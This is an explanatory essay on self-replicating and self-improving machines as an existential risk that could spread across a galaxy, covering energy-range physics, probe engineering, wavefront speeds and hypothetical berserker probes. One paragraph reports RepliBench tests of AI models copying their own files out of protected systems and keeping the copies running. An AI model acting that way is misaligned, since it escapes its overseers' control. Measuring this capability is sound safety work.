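# Self-replicating and self-improving machines as an existential risk across a galaxy

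## Which dangers could follow people from star to star?

Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that can travel between stars, but some researchers regard such machines as a danger to every civilisation in a galaxy where one is released. The case for worrying about them rests on physics and on a comparison with other large disasters, nearly all of which have a limited reach.

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently destroy its long-term potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished such dangers from global disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war with conventional weapons. His examples of existential risks include nuclear war, engineered viruses, bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves until they have eaten the biosphere, and a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any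 human) that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replication in general but, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, never applied his ideas to space technology. The attraction of such probes is their low cost. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that a sender need only build enough probes for one to copy itself in another solar system. The copies then go on to the rest of the galaxy at no further expense to the sender. A self-improving machine redesigns itself so that later versions can do more than the first. A machine could have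 either property without the other. For example, a probe could copy itself forever without getting any smarter.

The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, and the nearest star to the Sun is a little over 4 light-years away. A probe at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. The Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is why we see no sign of other civilisations when one has had time to fill the galaxy. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system, through the first reproducing molecule and the first complex cell, to an explosion of colonies across space. Nothing we can see has completed them all, so at least one must be very improbable. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps stop almost all dead matter from becoming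 a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. The silence is no threat if the hard step is behind us, but if it is ahead, something tends to stop civilisations at about our stage.

### Sandberg's question

On 10 April 2015 the journalist George Dvorsky published *12 Ways Humanity Could Destroy The Entire Solar System* on Gizmodo's io9. The light-hearted list includes particle accelerator accidents, warp drives, mutated von Neumann probes and runaway superintelligence. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute whom Dvorsky had consulted, responded on his own blog with *The end of the worlds*. He asked which threats reach far enough to endanger a civilisation that already lives on several planets or around several stars. The novelist Charles Stross replied to Sandberg, and Hanson replied to the others. These were all blog posts written within a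 short time, and their arguments are sketches.

Sandberg argued that if existential risk is the Great Filter, the reason we see no other civilisations, it must strike practically every civilisation that arises. Nuclear war, engineered disease and ecological collapse each affect one planet, so they would have to strike before a civilisation settles a second one. Sandberg saw no reason why they always should. People could easily have developed spaceflight long before they noticed uranium's unusual properties or worked out how genetics operates. Once there are fairly self-sufficient habitats elsewhere, any that survives can start a new civilisation. Existential risk can therefore answer the Fermi question only if the danger can extend beyond one planet.

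Most of Dvorsky's bigger disasters also fail on timing. A civilisation able to re-engineer a star or drive a ship by warping space would be old and very capable, and would have had ample time to send people elsewhere. Such accidents might irradiate a large region, but they would not follow the people who leave it. Sandberg made an exception for machines that replicate or improve themselves, which he called "a plausible, spatially unbound risk that could pursue". He also noted that they are a poor answer to the Fermi question, since the machines would then be the aliens we fail to see.

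### How far a burst of energy reaches

The mathematical part of the argument is short. Let a disaster release an energy $E$, and let $e$ be the dose, in energy per unit area, below which people survive. If the energy spreads evenly in all directions, then at distance $r$ it covers a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, and the dose there is $E/4\pi r^2$. Setting that equal to $e$ gives the range of the disaster:

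$$r = \sqrt{\frac{E}{4\pi e}}$$

The range grows only as the square root of the energy, so a burst a hundred times as powerful reaches ten times as far.

In an example Sandberg gave Dvorsky, Mars turns over about an hour into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that may be more stable than the ordinary kind. If 0.1% of the planet's mass came out as radiation, mostly hard gamma rays, it would shine at 1.59 × 10³⁴ watts, about 42 million times the Sun's output. Over an hour, that adds up to 5.7 × 10³⁷ joules. If $e$ is 10 kilojoules per square metre, the formula gives a range of about 2.3 light-years. According to *The 10 pc Neighborhood of Habitable Zone Exoplanetary Systems* (2024), that dose would destroy enough of an Earth-like planet's ozone layer that the planet might become uninhabitable. The range extends far beyond the Sun's outermost planet but falls short of the nearest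 star. To deliver the same dose 100,000 light-years away, the burst would need two billion times the energy, roughly what would be released by turning six-tenths of the Sun's mass entirely into gamma rays. This calculation ignores all the gas and dust in the way.

Sandberg remarked that a burst must reach the range of supernovae, the explosions of stars, before it sterilises interstellar volumes. Astronomers disagree about how far a supernova's lethal effects extend. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* (2025) uses 46 light-years for Type II supernovae, which mark the collapse of massive stars, and about 330 for Type Ia, the explosions of white dwarfs. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024) gives a lethal distance of 59 light-years for one model of the cosmic rays and only 10 to 26 for others. *Terrestrial Effects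 of Nearby Supernovae* (2023) gives a best estimate of about 65, within a range of 13 to 520. The distance is uncertain partly because the damage changes gradually with the dose. Calculations for gamma-ray bursts put the loss of ozone at roughly the 0.3 power of the dose, so no sharp line divides a deadly distance from a safe one. Still, even 520 light-years is only about half a percent of the width of the galaxy.

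A disaster can also send its energy out in a beam. If the beam covers a fraction $f$ of the sky, the energy at distance $r$ falls on an area $4\pi f r^2$, and the range becomes

$$r_f = \sqrt{\frac{E}{4\pi f e}} \propto f^{-1/2}$$

The affected volume is the fraction $f$ of a sphere with this longer radius:

$$V_f = f\cdot\frac{4\pi}{3}r_f^3 \propto f\cdot f^{-3/2} = f^{-1/2}$$

Focusing a burst into a beam increases the volume it affects. A burst squeezed into a hundredth of the sky reaches ten times as far, and its cone has ten times the volume of the sphere it would affect if it spread in all directions. Sandberg concluded in his post that a beam reaches further but affects a smaller volume, proportional to $\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of the sky the beam covers. He got this result by multiplying $f$ by the range instead of the cube of the range.

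Gamma-ray bursts, the most powerful beamed explosions known, are a natural example. *Are Local Group Dwarf Spheroidal Galaxies the First Safe Planet-hosting Environments?* assigns them a lethal range of about 3,300 light-years and a beam angle of 10 degrees. In its formula, the sterilised volume grows with the cube of the range, so a beam that covers only 0.4% of the sky sterilises as much space as a spherical explosion with a radius of about 510 light-years.

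This small error does not change Sandberg's conclusion. For any given energy and beam width, the range and volume are both finite, and nothing that happens after the release can enlarge them. Only an infinitely narrow beam would have an infinite range, and every real beam spreads. Anyone outside the cone, or far enough along it, is permanently safe from that burst.

### Three tests for a danger that spreads

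A spatially unbounded danger renews itself as it spreads, so the initial release of energy does not determine how far it can reach. The speed of light and the expansion of the universe still limit it. Sandberg's remarks on such dangers amount to three tests: whether the danger renews itself, whether it can cross space, and whether it moves towards those who escape.

| Danger | Renews itself | Crosses space | Moves towards those who escape |
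|---|---|---|---|
| War on one planet | No | No | No |
| Supernova | No | Yes, to a fixed range | No |
| Black hole | Only while matter is within its grasp | Only as a burst of radiation | No |
| Strangelets | Yes, if they exist and are stable | Perhaps, as drifting debris | No |
| Vacuum decay | Yes, if it is possible | Yes, at light speed | No, but nobody can outrun it locally |
| Replicating machines | Yes | If they are spaceworthy | If their design includes pursuit |

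A war on one planet may kill everyone there, if not with bombs then through its effects on the climate, but the smoke and fallout stay in that planet's atmosphere. According to Sandberg, a black hole absorbs a planet or a star, gives off a nasty blast, and then has nothing left within reach, although people tend to imagine it swallowing one thing after another without end. The range formula also applies to that blast.

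Strangelets are small lumps of strange matter. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), described how a newly formed strangelet might engulf atomic nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. That would pass the first test, but it is much less clear that strangelets pass the second. A converted planet might scatter fragments into space, as Sandberg told Dvorsky, but the fragments would have no engine. According to *Probing the Improbable* (2008), physicists expect the galaxy's magnetic fields to slow strangelets in open space, which then end up inside newly forming stars. Theory also gives little reason to think strangelets would pass the first test. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which examined the risks of an American collider for heavy atomic nuclei, found the catastrophe mechanisms "firmly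 excluded". *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion about the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva.

Besides the machines, the serious danger that could follow people from star to star is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a region could drop into a lower state, either spontaneously or after a violent enough disturbance. The boundary of that region would then expand at the speed of light, without needing fuel or guidance, and destroy all matter it met. There would be no warning, because no signal could arrive before the boundary.

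Nobody knows whether vacuum decay can happen. The collider reviews rule out a trigger in present experiments, largely because cosmic rays have been producing comparable collisions in nature for billions of years. *Probing the Improbable* explains that our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because even in a universe where such disasters were common, any observers would look back on a quiet past. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get round this problem by using the Earth's late formation date. If sterilisation were frequent, most observers should find themselves on older planets, so they concluded that a habitable planet suffers at most about one sterilisation per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that, on the original paper's assumptions, the chance of finding oneself on a planet of a given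 formation date does not depend on the catastrophe rate, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about that rate. If the reply is right, that bound disappears, and the probability of vacuum decay remains a question for particle physics.

Replicating machines pass the first test by definition, but whether they pass the other two depends on their design. Bostrom's biosphere-eating robots would be terrible on Earth but could not leave it. Sandberg thought accidental replicators would rarely be fit for space unless they arose among machinery that already moved through it, and he considered deliberate design the more serious problem. For the third test, he required only a tropism, a built-in tendency to head towards something, as a plant grows towards light. Machines that settle every star system in turn may not need even that, because they will eventually reach any system where refugees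 have stopped. They would need to pursue only people who keep moving or hide between the stars, and Sandberg believed such people would have a slim margin for outrunning faster, lighter machines.

### Why knowledge of the target matters

Sandberg also claims that an attacker who knows nothing about a target can wreck it only by pouring in enough energy or disorder. If the attacker does not know where the target is, the energy has to go in every direction at once, which is the case the range formula describes.

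Not knowing where a target will be greatly increases the energy an attacker needs. To deliver the same dose of 10 kilojoules per square metre to an Earth-sized planet ten light-years away, an attacker radiating in all directions would need about 10³⁹ joules. An attacker who knew exactly where the planet would be, and could confine the beam to its disc, would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ joules, comparable to 300 megatons of TNT. That is nearly a billion trillion times less energy. Such perfect aim is an idealisation, but a much less precise beam could still save most of the energy.

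An attacker who knows where a target is needs less energy to harm it, and one who also knows how it works can use even less by striking at whatever it depends on. Sandberg's extreme case was hacking, by which he meant finding the exact input that makes a system harm itself, and this may take almost no energy. From this he inferred that mindless threats will nearly always reach less far and do less damage than threats that minds have designed or that are themselves minds. This is also why self-improvement belongs in the argument alongside replication. A machine that copies itself to new places could also redesign itself to get better at finding out what is there and how to damage it.

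The "nearly" is necessary because vacuum decay is an exception. It is completely mindless, yet its range is greater than any weapon's. The information argument ranks only dangers that have to use energy on each target, and vacuum decay does not have to.

### What Stross and Hanson objected to

Stross disputed the assumption that distant habitats would be self-sufficient. In the passages of his essay that Hanson quoted on Overcoming Bias, he doubted that any habitat with fewer than several million people could maintain its machinery and culture, and he noted that building an outpost and shipping in supplies, as governments do in Antarctica, is vastly cheaper. This is a good objection, because if settlements on Mars depend on deliveries from Earth, a disaster on Earth kills them too, only more slowly, and the one-planet dangers that Sandberg had set aside matter again. Stross also suggested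 that a single civilisation of malicious probe builders could wipe out all others in the galaxy.

Hanson did not think Stross's scenarios added up to a large filter. He found it hard to see how a war would kill the last viable group of survivors, unless a viable group had to be very large. His own nightmare was a collapse of prey. In the standard equations, predators eat prey at a rate proportional to the product of the two populations, so the last few prey are hard to find and usually survive. Without that protection, an excess of predators eats everything and then starves, much as hungry people empty an unguarded granary. Hanson feared that cheap travel and good surveillance would remove this protection across the whole solar system, with our descendants as both predators and prey. He thought even the hundred billion or so comets around the Sun were few enough to map and track.

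Hanson's predators chase those who flee, so his scenario passes the third test, but it plays out around one star. He conceded that hidden colony ships already drifting towards other stars at close to light speed could prevent extinction, but argued that the collapse might come before anyone could launch them. A danger with a fairly short range could therefore destroy a civilisation if it struck early enough. Far fewer dangers could destroy one that has already spread to many stars.

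Ten years later, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) returned to the exchange and sorted dangers into those that threaten one planet, a few star systems or a whole galaxy. The last group included strange matter, vacuum decay, self-replicating machines, superintelligence and some more exotic possibilities. JordanStone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being physically possible and a 100% chance of ending a galactic civilisation if it began. The corresponding figures were 20% and 80% for strange matter, and 100% and 75% for self-replicating machines. These are one person's guesses with no model behind them. The boldest is the 100% chance that self-replicating machines are possible, because JordanStone takes for granted that a machine can cross interstellar space and build a working copy of itself at the other end.

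## Could machines copy and improve themselves across a galaxy, and how fast?

Whether JordanStone is right to take such machines for granted depends partly on logic and partly on engineering. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann addressed the logical question of whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. There was some reason to doubt it, because a factory is normally more complicated than the things it makes. Each generation of machines might therefore be simpler than its parent, until the line died out.

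### The universal constructor

Von Neumann described a self-replicating machine with four parts. A builder reads instructions and assembles whatever they describe. A copier duplicates the instructions without acting on them. A controller runs the builder and the copier in the right order. The fourth part is the instructions, which he pictured as a long tape. If the builder can make anything the tape can describe, including another builder, it is a universal constructor.

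To reproduce, the machine needs a tape that describes a builder, a copier and a controller. The controller starts the builder, which reads the tape and makes all three. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and turns that machine on. If the tape had to describe itself, it would also have to describe that description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the builder follow the tape's instructions and the copier duplicate the tape without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide, although biologists had not yet worked this out when he devised his scheme.

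The tape can also describe equipment unrelated to copying, such as a telescope, an engine or a weapon, and the offspring will then have that equipment too. Any change to the tape, whether an accident or an improvement, passes to all later generations. A machine that can rewrite its own instructions could therefore combine self-improvement with replication by building offspring of a better design.

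Von Neumann worked out the details of self-replication for an imaginary world, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Machines in that world need no raw materials to make parts. His result shows that self-replication involves no contradiction, but not that anyone can build a self-replicating machine out of rock.

Life is the usual evidence that matter can copy itself. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) point out that an acorn is essentially a one-gram, solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and that a spaceship carrying human couples, life support, a large database and a factory would already count as a von Neumann probe, though an impractical one. Neither example settles whether engineers could build a practical probe, because an acorn needs suitable soil, air and water, and the crewed ship would need a factory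 small enough to fly and able to make everything the ship contains.

### From arrival to launch

Machinery at home can launch a probe, but the probe has to carry its own means of stopping unless it can brake against something at its destination. It then needs raw material. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects a probe to look for asteroids and moons, build small scouts to survey the rest of the system, and only then choose a base. Asteroids contain useful metals, but no single asteroid has everything the probe needs, they follow different orbits, and their weak gravity makes loose material hard to handle. Ellery therefore proposes putting the factory on a large moon and bringing asteroid metal to it.

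He uses the Moon as his worked example. The pale rock of the lunar highlands contains aluminium, silicon, calcium and oxygen. Ilmenite, a mineral found in the dark plains, contains iron, titanium and oxygen. Hydrogen frees the iron from ilmenite, and an electric current through molten salt turns other oxides into metal. Nickel, cobalt and tungsten come from metallic asteroids. Carbon monoxide combines with such metals to form gases at different temperatures and pressures (nickel at 55 °C and ordinary air pressure, iron at 175 °C and 100 times that pressure), so a factory can separate the metals and then recover each one nearly pure.

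The difficult requirement is closure, which means that the system must make every part of every machine it contains, including the machines that make the parts, using only local materials and energy. If it cannot make one kind of bearing or chip, copying stops when the spares run out. Ellery keeps his designs simple for this reason. He would leave molybdenum and manganese out of the reactor steel because both are scarce on the Moon and hard to extract. For power, he chooses reactors that breed their fuel from lunar thorium, since fusion would need rare fuels.

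*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes, and its implications for the Fermi paradox* (Barlow, 2012) describes a probe as a team of machines that copies itself in stages. Robots explore the destination system and gather material. A slow assembler refines the material into components for a large factory, which then makes new robots and assemblers. Only the robots, the assembler and some starting supplies have to make the journey, because the factory is built after they arrive.

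Collecting fuel for the next launch may take longer than building the machines. Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, its copying machinery would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to reproduce, largely because fuel would accumulate so slowly. Barlow puts the mass of the fuelled probe at about ten million tonnes, some twenty thousand times that of the copying machinery.

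According to Ellery, Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, needs about 20,000 tonnes of helium-3, a light form of helium, which flying robots would have to filter out of Jupiter's atmosphere. A thousand robots of 100 tonnes each would take 20 years. If the ship also has to brake at its destination, it needs 38 times as much fuel, and the same robots would take 760 years. Ellery proposes building 1.5 million robots, which cuts the time to six months. A replicating industry can make that many robots, so the length of the stop depends heavily on how large the probe lets its industry grow before it launches anything.

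### What exists today

Nobody has yet built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw material. Barlow acknowledged this in 2012. Ellery calls self-replication a near-term capability but reports no finished machine in 2025. The experiments he cites cover individual steps in the process, such as extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from imitation lunar soil. The RepRap, a 3D printer designed to reproduce itself, prints many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the machine.

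Ellery calculates that a single 10-tonne seed could grow into 1.5 million factory modules on the Moon in six and a half years, or 13 generations of six months each. Every module makes two more per generation and keeps working, so the population triples each time, and 13 triplings give about 1.6 million. Together the modules would draw 3 terawatts of electrical power, nearly as much as the whole world uses now. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that a 10-tonne seed can achieve closure or that a copy would take six months. If each module could make only one other per generation, there would be about 8,000 after the same time.

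A more modest proposal is for a probe to copy most of itself and bring the remaining parts from home. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, mention an argument that small, partly self-replicating probes will soon be feasible. In a concept design by Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein, the first spacecraft carries its microchips and other complex electronics from home and makes simpler parts on site. Such a probe could be very useful to its owners, but it could not overrun a galaxy, because even if it made 99% of its own mass, it would depend on a supplier for the rest. If it left with chips for a thousand copies, there would never be more than a thousand copies, however much rock they found.

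Software is further along, because a program can copy itself onto computers that people have already built. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, splits self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's own files out of a protected system and keeping the new copy running. The best model at the time had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. By the end of 2025 the institute put the best success rates on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but still thought a real attempt unlikely to succeed. AI systems also now do part of the work of AI research, which is a form of self-improvement. This can lead to self-sustaining acceleration only if each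 round of improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder, and nobody has shown that it does. Both self-replication and self-improvement also rely on chip factories and power stations that people build and run, whereas a probe at another star would have to build its own.

A probe may need only fairly narrow intelligence. Barlow thinks it would have to be very good at answering questions such as what an asteroid is made of and whether a robot can move it to the factory, but would not need human-level initiative or judgement. Ellery doubts that today's language models are the right starting point, because they learn from text and do not act on the physical world. He prefers systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. If Barlow and Ellery are right, a machine could spread through the galaxy without being very good at improving itself.

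### How fast the front moves

Suppose such machines exist, and each one makes a copy, after which both keep copying. After $n$ rounds there are $2^n$ machines. The galaxy has about a hundred billion stars, and $2^{37}$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$, so 37 doublings would produce a machine for each star. If estimates of two to four hundred billion stars are right, it would take one or two more doublings. At a thousand years per doubling, this would take less than 40,000 years.

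However, light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the machines could not have reached most of those stars by then. Soon every star around the machines in the interior is taken, and only machines near the edge can reach new ones. From then on, the number of stars they hold grows with the volume they have covered. That volume grows with the cube of time until it is as thick as the galaxy's disc, and with the square of time afterwards. Barlow takes the disc to be 1,000 light-years thick, so machines spreading at a hundredth of the speed of light would switch from cubic to square growth after about 100,000 years.

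What matters over longer times is the speed of the wavefront, the moving outer edge of the region that the machines have reached. Let a probe travel a distance $d$ at speed $v$ and then spend a time $\tau$ building before its offspring leave. Each hop moves the front forward by $d$ and takes $d/v + \tau$, so the front moves at

$$v_w = \frac{d}{d/v + \tau} = \frac{v}{1 + v\tau/d}$$

The quantity $v\tau/d$ is the building time divided by the travel time. When it is small, the front moves almost as fast as the ships. When it is large, the front's speed $v_w$ is close to $d/\tau$ and barely depends on the speed of the ships.

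If machines travel in hops of 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), each flight lasts 100 years. If they then pause 100 years at each stop to build copies, the front advances 10 light-years every 200 years, or 0.05c, and crosses 100,000 light-years in 2 million years. With a pause of 1,000 years, the front advances 10 light-years every 1,100 years, and the crossing takes 11 million years.

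| Hop (light-years) | Ship speed | Building pause (years) | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1c | 100 | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 10 | 0.1c | 1,000 | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 10 | almost c | 1,000 | 0.01c | 10 million years |
| 100 | 0.1c | 1,000 | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 100 | 0.01c | 1,000 | 0.009c | 11 million years |

If hops are short and pauses are long, making the ships ten times as fast shortens the crossing by less than a tenth. Longer hops shorten it much more. Probes that fly ten times as far between stops can be a tenth as fast and still cross the galaxy in the same time, as the second and last rows show.

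The formula also shows a limit to how much self-improvement can speed up the crossing. Better designs might shorten the pause, speed up the ships or make longer hops safe, but even ships travelling at the speed of light without pausing would take 100,000 years. That is about 110 times faster than the 11-million-year example, and no machine could do better, however intelligent, unless known physics is wrong. Self-improvement could have a far greater effect on what the machines do after they arrive than on how soon they get there.

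These estimates assume that the hops form a straight line. In reality, stars are scattered, some probes fail, and some stops take longer than others, so crossings would be slower. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) gives a range of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, citing calculations by Michael Hart, Eric Jones and Frank Tipler, with the upper figure from Tipler. Over 100,000 light-years, those times correspond to average front speeds between one fortieth and one three-thousandth of the speed of light. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that a front moving at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would still reach every star within 2 billion years. Even that is only a fraction of the galaxy's age, so disagreements about engines do little to weaken the argument,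 and the uncertain step is whether a probe could copy itself.

### Barlow's directed scheme

The last row of the table uses the figures in Barlow's plan for exploring the galaxy. He assumes ships travelling at 0.01c, hops of at most 100 light-years, and 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and its offspring's departure, and he rounds the total to ten million years. He contrasts this with a study by Rasmus Bjørk, whose probes travelled ten times as fast but could not replicate, and needed about a hundred million years.

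The plan begins with probes to the 10 to 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years. They arrive between 400 and 2,000 years after the mission starts. Each one builds a factory and sends out between 1,000 and 10,000 probes of its own. This second generation can reach all of the roughly 15,000 stars within 100 light-years of Earth. Every new station reports to the one that sent it and receives instructions in return. After 4,500 years, people on Earth would have detailed data on every star system within about 30 light-years. Covering the galaxy would take about 1,000 generations.

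"Directed" means that Earth, not the probes, decides the course of the mission. Every 100 years the oldest stations request permission from Earth to continue, and if they get no positive answer for 1,000 years, they signal the rest to stop building replicators. A radio message can easily catch up with the front, which moves at less than a hundredth of the speed of light. While an order to stop crossed 10,000 light-years, the front would advance only about 90 light-years. Radio can also carry improved designs, and small courier probes can carry them at 0.1c if there is too much data for radio. An improvement made anywhere could therefore spread to all the machines much faster than the machines themselves spread.

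Barlow also proposes to replicate as little as possible. Once we know from the first million or so systems what a typical planetary system looks like, each branching station would send out only about ten complete probes to start the next generation. It would send robots without an assembler to every other star in its area, and these would eventually run out of fuel. This would reduce the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000. A wavefront could then cross the galaxy without converting much of it into machinery. Barlow estimates that a factory and 10,000 probes would use up at most a handful of minor planets and comets.

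One objection is that the expanding front might leave gaps behind it. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that a species spreads through the galaxy as a liquid percolates through a porous material, with some colonies founding others and some staying put. In some cases, his model leaves large regions empty. Barlow replies that his stations send out many more probes than Landis's colonies do, share information, and try again wherever probes have failed. Ellery adds that such models describe settlers who move when they run short of room, whereas an exploring machine sets out for every star it can reach. Both replies depend on the machines continuing to work and follow the plan for ten million years. If they often broke down or stopped exploring, they would leave gaps, and someone living in one might never meet a probe.

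### Beyond the galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether replicators could also travel between galaxies. They reasoned that a payload inert enough to survive a long flight between stars could probably survive a longer one, so most of the added difficulty is waiting. Their method, which they called exploratory engineering, was to work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve, without claiming that anyone knows how to build it yet. Their design assumes that anything that happens in nature can also happen under human control, and that people can automate any task they can perform.

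"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes a replicator that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. The paper bases this figure on comparisons with living things, such as the one-gram acorn, and uses Freitas's figure of 500 tons as an upper limit. Data would add little to the mass, because a gram could in principle store nearly $10^{21}$ bits at the density of DNA.

To power the launch of replicators, machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These would power the mining of material for more collectors, which would beam back energy for more mining. Each batch would take five years to process and put into orbit. Because the power supply would multiply with every cycle, Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed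 in the last four. This timetable assumes fully automated mines and factories that can expand as fast as their power supply, so the plan for launching replicators already depends on a form of replication.

Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, would then fire the probes at half, 80% or 99% of the speed of light. The launchers stay behind, but each probe has to carry a rocket to slow itself down. The rocket equation, in the form that applies near the speed of light, gives the change of speed $\Delta v$ as

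$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c} \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass of the probe before it brakes, $m_1$ is the mass that arrives, and $I_{sp}/c$ measures how much push the engine gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg use 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter, which releases energy by annihilating ordinary matter. These values give the following rounded launch masses for stopping a 30-gram replicator.

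| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the last column, which shows how long the Dyson swarm would need to collect the energy for every launch, assuming the collectors are one-third efficient and the launchers half efficient. With 500-ton replicators instead of 30-gram ones, the collecting times become 938, 11,400 and 4,390 years, which are still very short compared with the billions of years the journeys take.

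Cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies a probe can reach, because distant galaxies are moving away ever faster and a probe that travels too slowly never catches up with them. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 4 billion light-years away, and at 99% of the speed of light it could reach galaxies up to about 13 billion light-years away.

The design sends a separate probe to every galaxy, directly from home or from one of a few staging points outside the Milky Way, instead of relying on the stepwise front described above. The first replicator to arrive in a galaxy builds another Dyson swarm and launches probes at nearly every star there at once. Two or three generations are enough to reach everything. In the wavefront formula, this amounts to making $d$ so large that the pause no longer matters.

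Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust and the efficiency of the rockets as the most vulnerable parts of the design, and both enter the calculation through exponentials. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The authors assume that the probe survives anything smaller, repairs itself and folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. The number of probes to launch for each galaxy, so that one can expect to arrive, is

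$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the furthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, the exponent would be ten times as large and the number of probes would rise to several hundred trillion for a single galaxy. Shielding might solve the problem, and the authors leave it out of the calculation, but without it the longest flights depend on a quantity that nobody has measured well.

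The rocket estimates are just as sensitive to their assumptions. The fission probe weighs about a million times as much as the replicator it delivers. If the engine got half as much push from its fuel, that ratio would be squared, and the 30-gram replicator would need a probe of about 30 million tonnes. Braking against the target galaxy's magnetic field could remove most of that mass, but the paper also leaves this out. The 30-gram payload is itself a large assumption, since it is about seventeen million times lighter than the only detailed design the paper cites.

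Crossing the Milky Way is much easier for the machines. At Barlow's 0.01c, the same equation and fission engine give a braking ratio of only about 1.3, so a 500-tonne replicator would need roughly 150 tonnes of fuel and engine to stop. An engine half as good would raise this to about 330 tonnes. But a ship this slow would have to keep working for 10,000 years on a 100-light-year trip, which no machine has yet done, and the replicator would still have to be able to copy itself on arrival.

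## What would make replicating machines turn on people?

A machine that can cross the galaxy and copy itself would not necessarily harm anyone. Barlow's explorers, for example, would use up a few minor planets and comets in each system and report home. Replicating machines could become deadly if somebody designed them to kill, if copying errors changed them, or if people got in the way of their goal. Researchers have argued most about copying errors, but deliberate design needs the fewest assumptions.

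### Machines built to kill

Deadly probes are self-replicating probes that destroy civilisations or prevent new ones from arising. Many writers call them berserkers, after Fred Saberhagen's novels. Stross called their makers griefers, a gamers' word for players who enjoy ruining the game for others.

Cooper's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* retells Stross's scenario, in which someone builds a single self-replicating probe and programs it to look for solar systems with plenty of planetary material. On arrival, the probe takes the planets apart and turns them into a Matrioshka brain, a swarm of solar-powered computers large enough to catch all of the star's light. The brain then searches nearby stars for planets with oxygen in their air or for artificial radio signals. If it finds either, it targets the planet with a Nicoll-Dyson beam, an array of synchronized lasers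 powered by the star's entire output. Copies of the probe do the same elsewhere.

According to Cooper, the beam can hit targets hundreds of light-years away and would need under an hour to destroy a planet the size of the Earth. That is plausible if "destroy" means killing everything on the surface. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which would boil away the oceans in about ten seconds if all of it reached the Earth. Blowing the planet apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or a little over a week of the Sun's output.

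Aiming a laser at a distant planet is harder than making the beam reach it. A machine 100 light-years away sees the planet as it was a century ago, and the beam takes another century to arrive, so the machine has to predict the planet's position 200 years ahead. The Earth moves by its own width in about seven minutes, so for a narrow beam the prediction has to be accurate to within minutes. A wider beam fired for longer would allow a less accurate prediction. If each laser had a range of 300 light-years, roughly 100,000 of them could cover the galaxy's disc, or about one for every million stars.

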